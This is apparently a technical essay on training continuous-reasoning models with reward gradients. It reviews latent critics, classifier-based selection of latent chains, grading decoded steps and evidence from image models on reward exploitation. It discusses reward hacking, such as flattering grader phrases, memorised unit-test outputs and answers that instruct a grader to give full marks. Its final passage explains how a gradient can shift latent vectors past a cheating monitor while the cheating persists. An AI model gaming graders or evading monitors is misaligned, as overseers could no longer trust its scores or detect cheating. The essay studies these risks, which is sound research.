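When Özeren and Assenmacher trained the model and the critic in alternation, both losses fluctuated and accuracy did not improve. They suspected that the critic had become a moving target, so they reran the second phase with the linear layer frozen. The model's loss then fell smoothly, meaning the predicted reward rose steadily, but accuracy still did not improve.

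They attribute this to a mismatch between the frozen layer and the changing model, and to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A rising prediction with flat accuracy fits both explanations, but it would also occur if the critic's slope had already been wrong before the model changed.

There are good reasons to distrust the slope. A linear layer can't have the rapid wiggles of the sine example, but its slope is too uniform. Its score depends on $w^{\top} h$, where $h$ is a latent vector and $w$ is the layer's list of weights, so its gradient with respect to $h$ always points along $w$, and the critic pushes every latent vector in the same direction for every question. That direction might represent some general feature of good reasoning, but it can't move the model towards "8" on the pens question and towards "9" on the divisors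 question.

The critic's training data may have had a related weakness. The listed settings for Latent RL use one response per question at a temperature of zero, which makes the answer deterministic. If the critic's data came from the same settings, it never included both a good and a bad latent chain for the same question. Özeren and Assenmacher report a high ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A critic could achieve a high ROC-AUC by recognising easy questions. Raising the critic's score would then make the latent vectors for hard questions look like those for easy ones.

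A small experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Before training the model, one could move the latent vectors for a set of questions slightly along the critic's gradient, sample many answers, and measure accuracy. If accuracy didn't rise, the gradient was wrong from the start. If it rose at first but the gain disappeared during training, the mismatch or reward hacking would be the better explanation. The run was also short, since 10,000 questions in batches of 256 allow only about 39 updates. A longer run with a better critic might turn out differently.

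### Selecting latent chains instead of changing them

A critic can also be useful when its gradient isn't used to update the model. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, trained a classifier to predict from latent states whether an answer would be correct, and used it only to choose among chains the model had already produced.

One research team used Huginn-3.5B, a looped model that runs the same layers 32 times by default. Huginn starts each run from random noise, so the same question can lead to different latent chains. The team sampled five chains per training question, labelled each by whether its answer was correct, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier's ROC-AUC was close to 1.0 on SVAMP, a set of school mathematics problems, and about 0.8 on MBPP, a set of programming tasks.

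At test time, the method samples several chains, scores each one, and accepts chain $i$ with probability

$$\exp\!\big((r_i - r_{\max})/\beta\big)$$

where $r_i$ is its score, $r_{\max}$ is the highest score in the set and $\beta$ controls how strict the selection is. With $\beta = 0.2$, a chain that scores 0.4 below the best has a 14% chance of acceptance. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the method simply picks the highest-scoring chain. Du and colleagues warn that this works well only if the classifier is nearly perfect, because the selection may otherwise exploit its errors.

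| Benchmark | Huginn alone | Majority vote | Selection by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32.6% | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 26.5% | 26.9% | 30.5% |
| SVAMP | 51.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 50.0% | 50.4% | 51.7% |
| MBPP | 27.8% | 28.8% | 29.9% |

Selection helped on all five benchmarks. It also helped four ordinary language models, whose hidden states across layers replaced the latent chain. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 36.8% to 56.5%, although a majority vote also raised it to 52.9%.

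The small gain on SVAMP is surprising given the classifier's near-perfect ROC-AUC. The classifier may mostly separate easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between chains for the same question. The chains may also have reached the same answer too often for selection to matter, though Du and colleagues found 1,654 SVAMP problems with both right and wrong answers when they sampled each problem 100 times. The larger gain on GSM8K shows that the classifier can distinguish between chains for a single question, an ability that would be much harder to learn from one chain per question.

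In this experiment, Huginn computes latent states for each output token, and the states for later tokens depend on tokens already sampled. Some of the classifier's information may therefore have come from the answer text.

Selection can work even when errors in the scores make their gradient useless. If every score is within 0.01 of the true expected reward, the highest-scoring chain is at most 0.02 worse than the best one in the set, even if the error changes sharply between similar chains. Du and colleagues also prove that a more accurate classifier raises the expected rate of correct answers under selection, but their proof doesn't cover following the classifier's gradient. A real classifier may still badly overrate a few unusual chains, and sampling more chains raises the chance of drawing one of them. But selection can only choose chains that the model produces on its own, whereas a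 gradient can push the latent vectors into regions where the classifier has had no training data.

*SLPO* (2026) describes related work that keeps the model's weights fixed, samples latent chains in parallel, and combines them using a learned reward model.

### Decoding latent steps and grading the text

*LSRL* (Latent-State Supervised Reinforcement Learning; Ren, 2025) grades text decoded from the latent states rather than the states themselves. Ren ran Huginn with eight loops and decoded the state after each loop into a passage of text. GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial language model, graded each passage for its internal quality and its progress towards a solution. The total reward combined these grades with a bonus for a correct final answer, and GRPO used it to update 0.17% of Huginn's weights. The training set had only 500 GSM8K problems.

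Scoring the latent steps directly means converting each loop's state into discrete text, by sampling or another method, before the grader scores it. No derivative of the grade therefore reaches the state. The method keeps the original boundary between continuous states and the discrete answer, and adds a similar one at each loop.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 loops, no reinforcement learning | 13.49% | 5.61% | 24.07% |
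| 8 loops, reward for the final answer only | 14.54% | 6.32% | 24.62% |
| 8 loops, LSRL | 17.76% | 6.94% | 26.13% |
| 32 loops, no reinforcement learning | 24.87% | 11.24% | 27.97% |

Ren attributes about three-quarters of the GSM8K improvement to the grades for intermediate passages. With four loops, neither kind of reinforcement learning made much difference, and all three versions scored between 8.0% and 8.6% on GSM8K. Ren suggests that the early states don't yet contain enough reasoning to grade. The paper reports no repeated training runs, and the standard error of each GSM8K score is about 1 point.

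It is also unclear how the grades improved the model. The method sums them before the update, so each response receives a single advantage and the loss doesn't assign credit to individual loops. That advantage multiplies only the log-probability of the final solution. In Ren's algorithm as written, the model decodes the intermediate passages separately from the solution. Once the latent states are fixed, the grades would then be independent of the solution's wording, so their contribution to the gradient would average to zero. They could carry a useful signal if the passages and the solution shared sampled tokens in practice, or if the loss included the log-probabilities of the passages.

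*Beyond Imitation* (2026) introduces ATP-Latent, which trains a decoder to turn latent steps into text and rewards the model when the decoded steps are consistent with each other. This reward requires no reference answer, but a chain of steps can be consistent and still be wrong.

Ren found that the grader sometimes overrated arithmetic that mixed up units, which let the model "game" the reward at early loops. In one example, the decoded text after the third loop priced individual planks as if they were finished tables and reached a profit of $222,000 instead of $12,000. Such grading errors could have a large effect because the grades can outweigh the final answer in the reward. Ren gives the answer a weight of 0.7 and the grades a weight of 0.3, and describes this as favouring the outcome, but the grades are summed over eight loops and can add up to 2.3 points, while a correct answer adds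 0.7. A wrong solution with the best grades in its group could therefore receive more than three times the reward of a correct one with the worst grades.

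## What direct reward gradients would mean for reward exploitation

Ren's grader returned only a score, and the model still learned to game it. A pathwise gradient would also include the score's slope, which indicates how to change an output to raise the score. Some people therefore worry that differentiating a reward directly would make models exploit its flaws faster, or even lead them to pursue reward for its own sake.

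### From more information to two different risks

Pathwise updates raise a worry about reward exploitation because they use more information about the scorer than score-function updates do. If the scorer returns only 0 or 1, each answer in a score-function update reveals at most one bit about the scorer. A pathwise update backpropagates through the scorer to get one number for every coordinate of the output.

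This difference is limited in two ways. The slope describes the scorer only near outputs the model has already produced, and the optimiser uses it to change the weights without giving it to the model as input, so the model cannot reason about it. Of the training methods described so far, only relaxed answers and latent critics send the slope of a separate scorer into the latent steps. The mixed estimator does not, even if those steps are smooth, so continuous reasoning alone does not create the problem.

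One possible effect on behaviour is faster exploitation. If a neural grader gives extra credit to answers that include the phrase "as the marking scheme confirms", training might teach the model to add the phrase sooner or more often.

A reward-seeking model has come to pursue a high score, and would reliably choose getting one without completing the task over completing the task without getting one. A model that adds the flattering phrase out of habit might not make that choice, so evidence of exploitation is not enough to show reward-seeking.

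### The same average gradient

Unbiased estimators of the same objective have the same expected gradient. Suppose the grader gives 1 to "8", 0 to "6" and 1.2 to "8, as the marking scheme confirms", and the model produces these answers with probabilities of about 0.6, 0.4 and 0.0001. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the third answer's logit is $0.0001 \times (1.2 - 0.6) = 0.00006$. Exact summation includes this contribution in every update. With groups of 64 sampled answers, the third answer appears in only about one group in 157, but its contribution is then much larger. The average is the same, so reducing the variance does not, on average, push the model harder towards the answer the grader overrates.

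Lower variance lets the trainer make progress with fewer samples. Suppose an output has 10,000 coordinates with independent Gaussian noise, and the score is a linear function of them. The pathwise estimator gets the exact gradient from one output. The score-function estimator, with the expected score as baseline, needs about 10,000 outputs before its typical error is as small as the gradient. But this faster progress applies to everything the scorer measures, including its errors. If the gradient reflects both quality and scorer error, both estimators average to the same mixture. A trainer who stops after a fixed number of updates may find more exploitation with the pathwise method simply because that run has optimized the score further. A fairer comparison would stop both runs at the same reward, or at the same distance from the original model.

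In practice, the methods often don't optimise quite the same objective. A relaxed answer's gradient depends on how the scorer rates mixtures of tokens, which never appear in real text. Noise in the latent steps also changes the objective by averaging out narrow errors in a critic's score that a pathwise gradient through noiseless vectors would follow.

The choice of scorer may matter more than either of these. Unit tests have no useful derivative, so a trainer who wants a pathwise gradient might replace them with a neural network that predicts whether a program works. That network could overrate programs that the tests would reject, which would give the language model new errors to exploit even if the gradient of the network's score were exact.

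Two estimators with the same average still produce different individual updates, and the optimiser can change the averages by clipping or rescaling those updates. The two models have different weights after the first update, so they may end up at different solutions that score equally well.

### Continuous reasoning without a reward model

Some proponents of continuous reasoning argue, by contrast, that it could make alignment easier by removing the need for a reward model. For tasks that are hard to grade, such as writing jokes, trainers often fit a reward model to human ratings, and a language model can learn to exploit it. With continuous reasoning, a trainer could instead collect good answers and train on them with Coconut's loss, which involves no separate grader. These proponents accept that latent vectors are harder to read than a written chain, and that models acting through tools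 would still need reinforcement learning for their actions.

Critics reply that the objective alone cannot justify this ranking of training methods. JEPO pursues much the same objective with written reasoning by rewarding each sampled chain with the log-probability of a known good answer. Evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that work, can also lower a smoothed version of the loss. If backpropagation produces a better-aligned model, it must be because it tends to find more benign solutions, which the argument assumes without evidence.

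A more practical defence is that sampling may be too inefficient, so trainers who reject continuous reasoning will fall back on reward models. The argument is more plausible as a claim about which scorers people will use. But VeriFree and JEPO already train written reasoning without reward models, and Coconut's loss worked poorly without written steps as a guide. Even a perfect fit to the reference answers would constrain only what the model writes on the training questions, not how it behaves elsewhere.

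### Image and video models

Image generators provide the best evidence on exploitation because their outputs are continuous and people often score them with neural networks. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until an image remains. No step samples a discrete token, so a trainer can backpropagate from the finished image's score through these steps to the model's weights.

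Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used reward gradients to train image models with a method called DRaFT. They report that, when the reward came from a network that rates the beauty of images, DRaFT learned more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning. The images improved at first, but the model eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring picture every time. Randomly switching off 95% of the scoring network's units did not prevent this.

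Clark and colleagues also showed that training with the gradient can exploit a scorer's quirks. They trained the generator to make pictures of a mouse, a dog and a bear that an image classifier would label "cat". The animals kept their shapes but gained cat-like textures, because the classifier relied heavily on texture. In another experiment, they rewarded images that were hard to compress, and too much training produced an octopus with more than eight arms.

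Clark and colleagues' results also give a rough estimate of how much of an improvement depends on the scorer. Training on HPSv2, a model of human preferences, raised the HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.347. Training on a different preference model, PickScore, raised it only to 0.288, about a quarter of the gain. The rest is not necessarily exploitation, since the two scorers may measure different aspects of quality. They also found that scaling down the learned weight changes limited over-optimisation better than stopping early or penalising drift.

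The speed advantage can be even larger for video. *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reward gradient provides feedback for every pixel and frame, while a policy gradient provides one number for the whole video. The paper's method, VADER, raised the average aesthetic score on training prompts from 4.61 to 7.31, while a policy-gradient method reached only 4.63. In a separate test using a human-preference reward, people preferred VADER's video quality to the original model's in 79% of 100 comparisons, so the reward gradient brought a real improvement. But because the policy-gradient model barely raised its aesthetic score, the experiment can't show which method exploits the scorer more at the same reward.

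Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) make a closer comparison in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 with several methods, using the same 1.5 million prompts and the same reward, ImageReward, for each. The table also gives the ranking by human preference and an aesthetic score that they did not train on.

| Method | Uses the reward's slope? | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Human ranking |
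|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | 0.170 | 5.783 | not ranked |
| Policy gradient | No | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | No | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | No | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

DRaFT and the policy-gradient method reached similar rewards, but DRaFT's aesthetic score fell below the original model's while the policy-gradient model's rose. ReFL, which differentiates the reward of a predicted final image partway through denoising, earned the highest reward, but human judges ranked it fourth. Zhang and colleagues found that DRaFT and ReFL, which both use the reward gradient, often produced over-detailed images with high-frequency noise. RAFT, which trains on the model's own highest-scoring images and doesn't use the reward gradient, diverged in this experiment and came last.

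These results support the worry about exploitation, but they don't isolate the effect of the gradient estimator. To limit over-optimisation, Zhang and colleagues added the model's original training loss to their policy-gradient objective and clipped its updates. They don't describe adding the same loss to DRaFT. They also proposed the policy-gradient method themselves and reimplemented its competitors. Their method converged in about 1,000 updates, compared with 4,000 for DRaFT, but took 12.1 hours to train, compared with 8.4 for DRaFT. The large speed advantage that Clark and colleagues found for DRaFT therefore doesn't hold in every setting.

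Models trained with policy gradients also exploit image rewards. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the hypothesis that direct access to reward gradients makes DRaFT and ReFL more vulnerable to reward hacking. In its experiments, models trained with reinforcement learning consistently earned high scores for unrealistic images full of artefacts, across a wide range of rewards. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) argues that using one reward for every denoising step causes this exploitation by encouraging shortcuts. The ordinary score-function estimator also applies the final reward to every step, so this explanation is not specific to pathwise gradients.

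Some of the collapse comes from the objective. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) offers a proof that a model that simply maximises expected reward must collapse to a few images, whereas Clark and colleagues took the collapse as a sign of flawed rewards. If one image scores 0.90 and another 0.91, the model maximises expected reward by producing the second every time. If the original model produces each half the time and the trainer adds a penalty with a weight of 0.1 for drifting from it, the best policy produces the second image about 52% of the time. Any estimator that reached the maximum would give these results.

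### Where text differs from images

A small change to an image's pixels gives another valid image, so a tiny pattern that wrongly raises the score can survive in the finished output. Text has no valid answers between "8" and "6", so if a relaxed answer scores highly by mixing their embeddings in some odd proportion, the advantage disappears when the model samples a real token. The high score can still misdirect training, but people would see worse answers instead of a hidden pattern.

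A critic that scores latent vectors is more like an image scorer, because the vectors are continuous and the model passes them on without rounding them to tokens. Özeren and Assenmacher's model may have exploited its frozen critic, but they did not train a second model against the same critic with a score-function estimator, so their experiment can't show whether using the critic's gradient made exploitation worse.

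Language models can also exploit a grader through the meaning of their text, for example by including an instruction to award full marks. Such an answer may differ by many tokens from any the model currently gives, so the reward gradient near those answers might not point toward it. A model that has read about automated graders could produce the instruction by sampling, and a score-function update would then reinforce it. For exploits like this, exploration and prior knowledge may matter more than derivatives.

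The comparison is also more limited for tasks with exact checkers. Collapse is harmful when people want varied pictures, but a model should answer "8" to the pens question every time. Checkers can still have gaps. If a program's unit tests cover only four inputs, a model can pass by storing the four expected outputs, and it can find that solution through sampling alone.

### Whether training makes a model pursue reward

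The image experiments measure exploitation and provide little evidence about reward-seeking. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce models that seek reward. In a policy-gradient method, the reward multiplies an update that makes the sampled behaviour more likely. If the model answered "8" by working out the price per pen, a high reward strengthens that computation. Computations about reward are strengthened only if they were present and helped to produce the answer. On this view, a model that stores the expected outputs of unit tests has found an unintended solution, but this doesn't show that it cares about its score.

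Critics point out that a capable model would get more reward by predicting what the grader rewards than by trying to do the task, wherever the two differ. Gradient descent should then favour predicting the grader. The original defence of the argument relied partly on models having no concept of reward early in training, but its proponent has since conceded that language models learn the concept before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward could therefore be present from the start of reinforcement learning and be reinforced.

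The argument also concerns policy-gradient training without planning. A system that searches for the outputs a reward model scores highest is optimising that score by design, regardless of what its training reinforced. *∇-Reasoner*, which follows a reward model's gradient to improve answers while in use, is closer to such a system than a model trained with DRaFT, which no longer needs the scorer once training ends.

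A pathwise update can push an output in a direction that no sample has explored, so reward can no longer be described as a multiplier on sampled behaviour. This weakens one part of the argument. But the slope at the output depends only on the output. Suppose one model works out the price of the pens, another predicts which answer the grader will score highly, and both produce the same relaxed answer. The grader returns the same score and slope to both. Backpropagation then adjusts whichever computation each model used, and nothing in the signal itself favours the computation that represents the grader.

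Predicting the grader would increase a model's reward if the grader's errors varied between questions in a pattern the model could learn. Score-function updates would also reinforce this ability, though perhaps more slowly. The claim that pathwise gradients make models more reward-seeking therefore needs evidence that these gradients lead to grader prediction more easily than to other solutions with the same reward.

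Access to the reward's slope could reduce one kind of misalignment. A model trained on sampled rewards can learn any rule that agrees with those samples, including one that fails on new questions. Slopes eliminate some of these rules, because two functions can agree at every sampled point and still have different slopes there. This helps if the reward captures what people want, but a model that follows a flawed reward more closely also copies its flaws more closely.

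One could test for reward-seeking by training two models with different estimators against the same grader until they earn equal rewards, then giving both a prompt that describes a new grader that rewards something unrelated to the task. A model that had learned only to flatter the first grader with a particular phrase would probably keep using that phrase. A model that pursued reward would be more likely to switch to whatever the new grader favours. Ordinary instruction-following could produce the same switch, so the test would need a comparison with the untrained model.

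### What a readable answer keeps open to inspection

When the reward comes from a sampled answer, people can later read that answer, run more unit tests on it or give it to a second grader. If a model learns to exploit the grader by writing "as the marking scheme confirms", a trainer can find the phrase in its answers, correct the grader and score the stored answers again.

The latent steps that led to the answer get no such check. The mixed estimator strengthens whatever makes a high-scoring answer more likely, so a latent chain that computes the price and one that predicts what the grader will accept receive the same reward if they lead to the same answer. A written chain of thought might reveal the difference, although a model can write reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. To find the difference in latent vectors, a trainer has to decode them or intervene on them.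 Interventions can show that the vectors matter without showing what they represent. In Kshirsagar's chess model, replacing the latent thoughts with a fixed vector had no detectable effect on the legality of its moves.

Moving the reward to the latent vectors would also remove the readable record of what earned the score. A trainer could still sample answers and check them separately. If the critic's predictions rose but the answers didn't improve, that would be a warning of exploitation or a bad critic. This check works only while the answers stay out of the critic's training data, because a critic trained on them would no longer be independent of them.

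A similar problem arises if the reward includes a monitor that checks the latent vectors for signs of cheating. Suppose the monitor measures a vector's component along one direction, and a vector of length 50 has a component of 2. The monitor's gradient points along that direction, so shifting the vector by 2, or 4% of its length, brings the reading to zero. The shift leaves every perpendicular component unchanged, and if the model also represents the cheating in those components, it can keep cheating undetected. The pathwise gradient supplies this shift directly, while a score-function update could find it by trial and error.
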